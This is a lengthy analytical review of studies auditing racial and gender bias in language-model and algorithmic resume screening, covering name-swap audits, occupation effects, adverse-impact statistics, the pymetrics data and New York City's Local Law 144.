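| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53 | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that clearly favored White names or men. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names and four showed no clear racial gap. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women.

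Two details in the paper look wrong. It dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early. It also reports that GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13 percent of applicants in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt. No other model's rate differs by more than 9 points between the two tests, so I would put little weight on GPT-oss-120b's race result.

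Despite its near-zero gender gap, GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the man and the woman in 7.1 percent of pairs, favoring the man in 1,738 pairs and the woman in 1,684. Noise could produce that split, but so could a preference for men in some occupations and women in others. Gao and colleagues don't report results by occupation, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

### Did post-training cause the reversal?

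Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful or biased answers. In their account, the earliest models reproduced the pro-White patterns in their training text, later post-training led models to favor minority names, and better methods then moved them toward neutrality. Gaebler and colleagues had also suspected post-training when the models in their Texas audit slightly favored women and non-White applicants. Neither study tested the idea by changing a model's post-training.

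Only one of the fourteen models, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023, so anything unusual about it could explain why it differs from the rest. It had also been through post-training, so post-training can explain the difference only if developers changed their methods.

GPT-3.5-turbo's 91 percent acceptance rate probably doesn't explain its preference for White names. Under the logistic approximation used earlier for yes-or-no decisions, a gap of 2.12 points at that rate implies a name effect of about 0.26 on the log-odds scale. Llama-3.1-8B's larger gap, at a 42 percent acceptance rate, implies an effect of only about 0.12. GPT-3.5-turbo's high acceptance rate therefore made its preference look smaller than it would have at a moderate rate.

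Results from the other models give the explanation little support. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B four months apart, yet their racial gaps differ by 2.85 points. That is slightly more than the 2.73-point difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which Gao and colleagues treat as part of a change between generations. Newer models are also not clearly closer to neutral. The newest, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result for five recent models fits a move toward neutrality better, though their study could have missed small effects.

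Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, and they take this as a sign of a common cause in post-training. The figures in the table give a correlation of 0.31 for the 13 models with both results, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023.

Other evidence about early models is mixed. Iso and colleagues found widespread racial and gender bias in LLaMA-1 and almost none in later Llama models, which supports some change between generations. But Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable race or gender bias in a small number of models, though Gao's team objects that the study's resumes differed in education and experience as well as names. GPT-3.5 favored women when it had to choose among candidates in the earlier audit by Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, so its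 preference for men in the yes-or-no test doesn't hold across all tests.

A better test would compare the same model before and after post-training. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied 29 models and 177 occupations and concluded that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) gives these traits more influence on hiring decisions. This supports the idea that post-training matters, but it is evidence against the claim that better alignment has made models neutral.

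### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 resumes with randomized applicant identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the researchers say these biases could affect the job opportunities of hundreds of thousands of workers.

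With this many resumes, randomization should balance job titles and other details almost perfectly between groups. If half the resumes had women's names and the scores were independent, the standard error of the gender gap would be only about 0.003 standard deviations, so even a trivial gap would be statistically significant.

The lower scores for Black men seem to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that most later models favor Black names. But both can be true of the same screener. Suppose that it gives these average scores, which are invented:

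| | Men | Women | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White names | 70 | 71 | 70.5 |
| Black names | 69 | 73 | 71 |

Resumes with Black names score half a point higher overall, but those with Black men's names score lowest of the four race and gender groups. An audit that reports only the overall racial gap would miss this disadvantage. Gao and colleagues tested all four combinations of race and gender, so they could check for this pattern without running new prompts.

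### A well-known result and its correction

Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit of three embedding models produced one of the best-known findings in this field. They gave every applicant the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, so that the surname wouldn't be a confound.

Wilson and Caliskan ran a separate statistical test for each model and occupation. White names were significantly favored in 85.1 percent of the race tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. These are shares of tests, so they don't mean that a White applicant had an 85 percent chance of being selected. The total number of tests is unclear. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a summary for the Brookings Institution, gives 27, but 8.6 percent of 27 is 2.3, which isn't a whole number of tests.

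The racial result also depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. Matching name frequencies differently could change which race the models favored in most tests, so there is good reason to doubt that the 85.1 percent figure measures a response to race alone. Shortening the resumes, which made the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2 percent.

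The gender result appears to have been backwards. The original abstract says that the models favored women's names in 11.1 percent of tests, and the Brookings summary says they favored men's names in 51.9 percent and neither in 37 percent. Pin, a recruiting software company, reports that an August 2026 erratum traced these results to a code bug that swapped the two genders. Pin says the corrected figures are 51.9 percent for women and 11.1 percent for men, and that the results for race and for combinations of race and gender are unaffected.

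A vendor's article is weak evidence for a correction to a scientific paper, but the paper's own results also support the correction. Black women's names were favored over Black men's in 66.7 percent of tests, while Black men's were favored in only 14.8 percent. Wilson and Caliskan also wrote that the differences between White men and White women were much smaller. With these results, it is unlikely that men's names were favored by a wide margin overall.

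Black men did worst in these tests, and white men's names were significantly favored over theirs in every one. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how large these gaps were. For one of the models, GritLM, the researchers took the top 50 candidates for each job description and divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. The ratio averaged 0.763 and was below the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact in 55 percent of cases.

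Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher, so chance alone pushes it below 1. If each of the 50 places were equally likely to go to either group, independently of the others, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in 48 percent of cases. This is only a rough baseline, since versions of the same resume tend to rank close together. The finding that White men led in every test is much stronger evidence of a consistent racial difference, although the frequency of the names could still partly explain it.

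### Why one average isn't enough

A simple formula shows how a gender gap can disappear from an average. Let $g_o$ be the average score of women minus that of men in occupation $o$, $f_o$ the share of women who work in it, and $\bar f$ the average of those shares across the occupations tested. If the gap changes steadily with the share of women,

$$g_o=a+b\,(f_o-\bar f).$$

The second term averages to zero across all the occupations, so the average gap is $a$. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is positive, the average gap is zero even though the screener favors men in male-dominated jobs and women in female-dominated ones.

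The choice of occupations can also determine which gender seems to be favored. For example, a hypothetical screener might give women 0.05 extra points for every percentage point by which their share of an occupation exceeds 50, and subtract 0.05 for every percentage point below 50. An audit would find men ahead by 1 point if its occupations averaged 30 percent women, but women ahead by 1 point if they averaged 70 percent.

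Human employers show a similar pattern. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, combined 37 US audits from 1990 to 2022, covering 243,202 applications. They found no significant gender discrimination overall, but the gender mix of an occupation predicted the direction of bias.

#### Ninety-eight occupations

A study by researchers at Bocconi University, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, found that gender gaps in language models' resume screening varied by occupation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the main experiment used six models to generate 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations, with the gender in each prompt assigned at random. The average screening gap was near zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

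In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, comments on the size of the effects. The score gap was about 2.7 percent in the most segregated occupations. In occupations with fewer than 10 percent women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. The average gap in recommended pay was 1.6 percent, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Asking the models to be neutral barely helped, but asking them to favor women changed scores by more than 20 percent.

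This experiment differs from a matched-resume audit because the models wrote the resumes after being told the applicant's gender. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could identify it 81 percent of the time. A gender gap on these resumes can therefore come from their wording as well as from the screener's response to gender, so the combined gap can't be attributed to names alone. The researchers designed the study to separate the two sources, and both matter to someone who uses AI to write a resume.

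The study is also better at showing a pattern across occupations than at judging any single one. If its 35,280 resumes are split evenly, each combination of occupation and model has 60. If half of those are for women and half for men, and scores have a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), the standard error of one gender gap is about 1.3 points. Testing 98 occupations separately would produce about five false alarms at the usual 5 percent level. Grouping occupations by their share of women avoids most of this problem.

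#### Six occupations in Mexico

Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, tested far fewer occupations, but with many more resumes for each. They used 2,350 synthetic CVs for each of six jobs, 14,100 in all, with names, employers and places common in Mexico. GPT-4o scored every CV from 1 to 10, then scored it again with the opposite gender and a new first name. The CVs stated the applicant's gender, so the model didn't have to infer it from the name.

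The researchers gave the model CVs in groups of ten. For the second round, they put every CV into a new random group and changed the order. This prevents one set of competitors from giving either gender a systematic advantage, although it adds some noise to each comparison.

GPT-4o gave higher scores to women for nursing and primary school teaching, and to men for truck driving and software development, in line with the share of women in each job. But it also favored women for chief financial officer, a male-dominated role. The researchers cite a Mexican experiment in which students ranked men more favorably for financial manager, so the model wasn't simply reproducing that preference.

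Using one job per field also makes the result for chief financial officers harder to interpret. It could reflect the seniority of the title, the field of finance, or the CVs used for that job. Testing accountants and finance managers as well would help separate these explanations.

The effect of age also varied by occupation. When the researchers changed only the stated age, older applicants fared slightly worse for technical or physically demanding jobs and slightly better for caregiving ones.

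### Comparing the audits

The table compares these audits with three others described earlier. "Same" means that every version of a resume had the same job titles.

| Audit | Resumes | Job titles | Signal | Format | Models | Favored group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Random combinations of details | Same | First name and surname | Yes or no | 14 chat models | White names and men in the 2023 model; mostly Black names and women in later ones |
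| An and colleagues | About 361,000, randomized | Balanced on average | Randomized identity | Score | 5 chat models | Women; Black men scored lower |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 554 real resumes | Same | First name | Similarity ranking | 3 embedding models | White names; women, after the correction |
| Bocconi study | 35,280, written by models | Not matched, since gender could affect the text | Gender in the prompt | Score and suggested pay | 6 language models | Near zero on average; often the majority gender in the occupation |
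| Cruz and colleagues | 14,100, synthetic | Same | First name and stated gender | Score, in groups of ten | GPT-4o | Depends on the occupation |
| Rozado | Pairs for 70 professions | Balanced by swapping names | First name | Choice between two | 22 chat models | Women |
| Karvonen and Marks | 111 real IT resumes | Same | Name and pronouns | Yes or no, with company details | Open and closed chat models | Black applicants and women |
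| Nghiem and colleagues | 5,118, from career records and O*NET | One title per occupation code, and same | First name and surname | Summary, then score | 4 writers, 2 judges | Black and Hispanic women when GPT-4o-mini read the resumes; little difference with summaries |

The matched audits tested different job titles, which could help explain why their results conflict. For example, Gao and colleagues used entry-level vacancies, while the Mexican study included chief financial officers. If the effect of a name depends on the job title, both results could be correct for the jobs tested.

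The audits found more similar patterns across occupations than average gender gaps. In Rozado's test, the models picked women more often than men in every profession, and women's lead tended to be larger in professions where more women work. In the formula, Rozado found a large positive $a$ and the Bocconi researchers found one near zero, but both found a positive $b$. The mix of occupations can't explain the difference in $a$, because Rozado found women ahead even in male-dominated jobs. The test format might explain it, since Rozado's models had to pick one of two similar applicants.

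At least one large study found an average gap in the other direction. eWeek reports that Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi ran more than 40 million simulations with 332,044 Indian job ads and several mid-sized open models. Most of the models recommended men over equally qualified women, especially for higher-paying jobs. One was a Llama-3.1 model, from the family that slightly favored women in Gao and colleagues' audit. The wording of the ads may partly explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues' prompts contained no job descriptions. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions in its assessments.

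On race, the largest disagreement is that Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for White names, while later chat models tended to favor Black names. There are two plausible reasons. Embedding models measure similarity and don't answer questions, so they may not get the training that teaches chatbots to avoid discrimination. The White names were also more common in text. Running the same resumes and names through both kinds of model would test the first explanation, and balancing the names' frequencies would test the second.

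GPT-3.5-turbo favored men in Gao and colleagues' audit, but An and colleagues' study, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo among its five models, found higher scores for women. Differences in the format, the resumes and the model version could all contribute to this conflict. Considering race and gender together can resolve the conflict over Black applicants but not this one, because both studies report an overall gender gap.

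Results for software development also conflict. GPT-4o scored men higher for this job in Mexico, while Rozado found women ahead in every profession. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favor of women on IT resumes with a group of models that included GPT-4o. The Mexican CVs used different names, employers and schools, and they stated the applicant's gender. Stating gender might matter, because the Bocconi study got different results from stated gender and from names.

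*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to studies that test a single condition and rarely check whether their method can detect bias. Researchers could start with the Mexican result by rerunning the software developer CVs with the stated gender removed and the names left in, then asking GPT-4o to score each CV alone instead of in a group of ten. If the preference for men disappeared at either step, they would know which part of the design had produced it.

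## How far the results carry over to real hiring

Real applicants differ in their careers as well as their names. Anyone checking an employer for discrimination usually starts by comparing the share of each group that passed the screen. A screener can have adverse impact on real applicants without a name effect, or the reverse.

### A screener that ignores names

In this invented example, 200 White and 200 Black applicants have done much the same work, but some have the title Project Manager and others Project Coordinator. The screener never reads names. It passes 70 percent of the managers and 30 percent of the coordinators.

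| | Managers | Coordinators | Passed | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White applicants | 120 | 80 | 84 + 24 = 108 | 54% |
| Black applicants | 60 | 140 | 42 + 42 = 84 | 42% |

As in the nursing example, the name effect is zero and the 12-point gap comes entirely from the job titles. If an audit put "Project Manager" on every resume, 70 percent of each group would pass. That result would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how Black applicants fare with this screener.

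More generally, let $s(x,g)$ be the pass rate of resume type $x$ under a name from group $g$, and $p(x\mid g)$ the share of that group's applicants who have such a resume. The gap in selection rates between White and Black applicants is then

$$S_W-S_B=\sum_x p(x\mid B)\,[s(x,W)-s(x,B)]+\sum_x[p(x\mid W)-p(x\mid B)]\,s(x,W).$$

The first sum is the name effect on the resumes of real Black applicants. The second is the effect of the two groups having different resumes. A matched audit estimates only the first, and only if its resumes resemble the real ones. The two sums can also cancel. If a screener favors White names by 5 points but Black applicants' resumes are strong enough to make up the difference, the selection rates are equal.

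Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and the same 801 Texas teaching applications for both a name test and a comparison of the real applicants. In the name test, women and minority applicants scored moderately higher. Among the real applicants, the result depended on the cutoff. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating of 5 more often than White applicants, but White applicants more often got at least a 4. With a cutoff of 3, the groups were nearly equal. These estimates are imprecise, so the reversal could be due to chance.

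The researchers call a name test "typically a conservative measure of disparate impact," because a screener can penalize a group through details other than the name. The measure is conservative when those details add to the name effect, but with a cutoff of 4, they seem to have counteracted it.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators use a threshold of 0.8 for adverse impact, known as the four-fifths rule. It applies to the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the example, the ratio is 42/54, or 0.78, just below the threshold.

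Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also require the gap to be statistically significant. With selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, group sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, and an overall selection rate of $\hat p$, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)}}.$$

A difference in selection rates is statistically significant at the 5% level if its z-score reaches 1.96 in either direction. With 200 applicants per group, the z-score in the example is 2.4, so the screener fails the test. With 100 per group and the same selection rates, the z-score is only 1.7, and the difference is not significant.

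The same percentage-point gap between two groups' selection rates produces a lower ratio at a selective employer than at a lenient one. Rates of 10 and 7 percent give a ratio of 0.70, while rates of 90 and 75 percent give 0.83, although the second gap is five times as large.

A low ratio can lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the screener serves a real business need. If so, the question is whether a less discriminatory procedure would serve that need equally well.

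### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained decisions from a screening product that employers were using, which researchers can rarely do. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it used game results to train a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The model then recommended or didn't recommend each applicant. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

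When the researchers pooled all the applications, they found no adverse impact. The models recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is therefore 0.90.

The researchers then tested each position separately, in line with US guidelines, and corrected for the large number of tests. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6 percent had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3 percent against Asian applicants. Black applicants sent 25.87 percent of their applications to these positions, and Asian applicants sent 14.74 percent. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have gone forward.

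The team's summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 26 and 15 percent as shares of applicants. In the paper, they are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 30.7 and 18.5 percent. The summary also says that these tools increase racial bias, but the study can't show that because it has no data on how the same employers would have chosen without the tool.

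Stanford HAI illustrates how pooling hides the problem with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. In the actual data, such cancellation seems to matter less, because only 0.5 percent of positions had adverse impact against White applicants. The pooled figure mostly mixes a minority of positions that had adverse impact with many that didn't, which dilutes the effect.

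Adverse impact was more common in some occupations than in others. The table gives the percentage of positions where it occurred, with the number of positions tested in parentheses.

| Occupational group | Against Black applicants | Against Asian applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and mathematical | 16.7 (48) | 11.5 (61) |
| Management | 14.7 (34) | 0 (36) |
| Business and financial | 13.9 (115) | 7.1 (140) |
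| Office and administrative support | 7.3 (41) | 4.7 (43) |
| Sales | 3.1 (64) | 1.5 (68) |
| All positions, including other and uncoded ones | 10.6 (772) | 5.3 (883) |

Many of these percentages represent only a few positions. The 16.7 percent for computing jobs is eight positions, and the 3.1 percent for sales is two.

Games are very different from resumes, so these figures don't show how often a language model that reads resumes would have adverse impact. But the study is a real case of what the project manager example illustrates. The pymetrics models scored people on how they played and never used their names, so a name swap would have found no effect. The vendor also tried to remove group differences from each model before using it. One possible reason this didn't work is that later applicants differed from the people in the data the vendor used to check the model.

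About 60 percent of applicants didn't report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions with too few applicants whose race was known. They expect that they missed some adverse impact as a result. Their count of affected positions is probably too low, but the percentage could be too high or too low. They also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say whether the models were choosing the better ones.

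#### One screener, many employers

The pymetrics data also show that when many employers use the same vendor, some applicants can be rejected everywhere they apply. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 percent for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers ran the same comparison on the data of Kline and colleagues, whose employers mostly made separate decisions, and found that about as many applicants were rejected by every employer as would be expected by chance.

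Even a small name effect in a popular language model could do more harm than the same effect in one employer, because many employers may use the same model. An applicant turned down by one prejudiced manager can try another company, but an applicant turned down because of the model's bias may well be rejected again if the next company uses the same model with a similar prompt.

### What New York City requires

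New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, on July 5, 2023. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

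The law therefore tests for adverse impact, not name effects. A screener that marked down Black names could pass if its Black applicants were stronger than its other applicants, while the name-blind screener in the example would have a poor ratio. However, JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the result. Employers also decide whether the law covers them, and Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

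The audits may also hide the pattern that Bommasani and colleagues found. A vendor can give the auditor data from several employers, and the city's example calculation appears to merge those data. Merging the pymetrics data in this way would have produced the reassuring ratio of 0.90.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed New York City's Local Law 144 as in effect in August 2026, but the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective." DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

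This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes an agency with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, and tells companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

An employer with a bad ratio may face a claim under other laws. According to Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026), New York State has amended its human rights law to ban practices that have a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. Federal liability for such practices is less certain because a 2025 executive order put it under scrutiny.

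### Do synthetic resumes understate bias?

Nghiem and colleagues argue that their synthetic resumes probably give "a conservative lower bound on real-world bias" because real resumes contain more clues to an applicant's group. But Castleman and colleagues warn against treating synthetic tests as "lower bounds on real-world performance." They argue that synthetic resumes may differ subtly from human-written ones, that results depend on which model wrote the resumes, and that real candidates seldom differ by a neat number of qualifications.

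These statements conflict less than they seem to, because both groups warn that real hiring could be worse than the test. Castleman and colleagues refuse to treat their results as a lower bound on performance, which would guarantee that the model chooses between candidates at least as validly in practice. Nghiem and colleagues say that the bias is probably at least as bad in practice. But Castleman and colleagues' reasons also count against a bound on bias, because unknown differences between synthetic and real resumes could increase or decrease the effect of a name.

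In the study's own check on real resumes, seven of the nine models declined to choose between equally qualified candidates more often than they did with synthetic resumes. The average increase across all nine was 8 percentage points. On this measure, the synthetic test made most models look worse than they were, partly because the models were generally more reluctant to choose between real resumes. Claude Sonnet 4 declined less often with real resumes, in 82 percent of pairs compared with 95 percent of synthetic pairs. The check used very few resumes, so these results are not strong evidence.

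Testing with "strongly-typed U.S. names" should overstate the average penalty in real hiring, although Nghiem and colleagues also count such names among the conditions that may make their estimates conservative. If a screener takes 4 points off only for recognizably Black names, and 40 percent of Black applicants have one, the average loss among Black applicants is 1.6 points.

The reported flip rates of roughly 5 to 10 percent can't be compared directly with the larger 50 percent callback gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The callback gap is a relative difference between groups, while a flip rate is a share of pairs and includes changes in both directions. We therefore can't use the two numbers to tell whether the bias is larger in the lab or in the field.

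Other features of the tests could make their estimates too low or too high. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic company details greatly increased the gaps in several models, so a bare prompt may give too low an estimate. But researchers usually match their resumes to the vacancy, while real employers also get many applications that are far too weak for a name to change the decision, so the tests may overestimate the gap across all applicants. The estimates are a lower bound only if the factors that lower them outweigh those that raise them, which nobody has shown.

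### From a bare model to a hiring product

Most of these audits prompt a general-purpose model directly. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies also use models without adapting them, though they say business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to find. If they are right, the audits test something fairly close to what those employers use.

A commercial product may add its own instructions, which can change the results substantially. When Castleman and colleagues reworded their prompt by hand without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B declined to choose in 89 percent of equally qualified pairs, up from 37 percent, and its accuracy on unequal pairs fell from 96 to 69 percent. When a language model reworded the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 declined in 72 percent of equal pairs, down from 95 percent. Instructions meant to reduce bias don't necessarily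 do so. Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, and the disparities persisted.

The vendor may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples such as the resumes of the employer's past hires. If those people mostly came from one group, the model may learn to favor traits common in that group. The pymetrics models weren't language models, but they were trained on data from current employees in this way. An audit of the original model would miss anything the model learned during fine-tuning.

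Products often have several stages, such as a filter for required licenses before the model reads any resumes. Suppose the filter passes 20 percent of each group, and the model then passes 50 percent of the remaining White applicants and 45 percent of the remaining Black applicants. Overall, 10 percent of White applicants and 9 percent of Black applicants get through. The gap is 5 percentage points at the model stage and 1 point overall, but the impact ratio is 0.90 in both cases.

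If the filter has its own impact ratio, the two stages' ratios multiply, as long as the same group is ahead at both stages. Two ratios of 0.88 give 0.77 overall, so a hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even though each stage satisfies it.

### What human reviewers add

Many employers leave the final choice to a person, who might correct the model's bias or adopt it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), people chose between candidates with advice from a racially biased AI. According to *BiasLab* (2026), they followed the AI's preference up to 90 percent of the time, but chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they had no AI.

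The 90 percent is a maximum, so the typical effect was presumably smaller. It also overstates how often people followed the AI, since they would sometimes have picked the same candidate anyway. For example, if two candidates were equally good, a reviewer who followed the AI 80 percent of the time and otherwise tossed a coin would pick the candidate it recommended 90 percent of the time.

The finding that people chose equally across races without AI is harder to apply to real employers, who favored White names in both large field experiments. People who know they are in a study may take more care than a recruiter with many applications to review. If a recruiter is already biased, advice from a less biased model could make their choices less biased.

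Research on real workplaces is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less traditional candidates, and another in which people who used an algorithm discriminated more than people who decided alone. Reviewers also don't always follow a ranking. In one of the cited studies, with smaller numbers of applicants, people in the bottom half of the ranking still made the shortlist 18 to 31 percent of the time.

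This is much less likely when there are thousands of applicants. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, and the researchers believe employers very probably rejected most of the people the models didn't recommend. A recruiter who would treat Emily and Lakisha alike won't see Lakisha's resume if the model has already removed her from the list.
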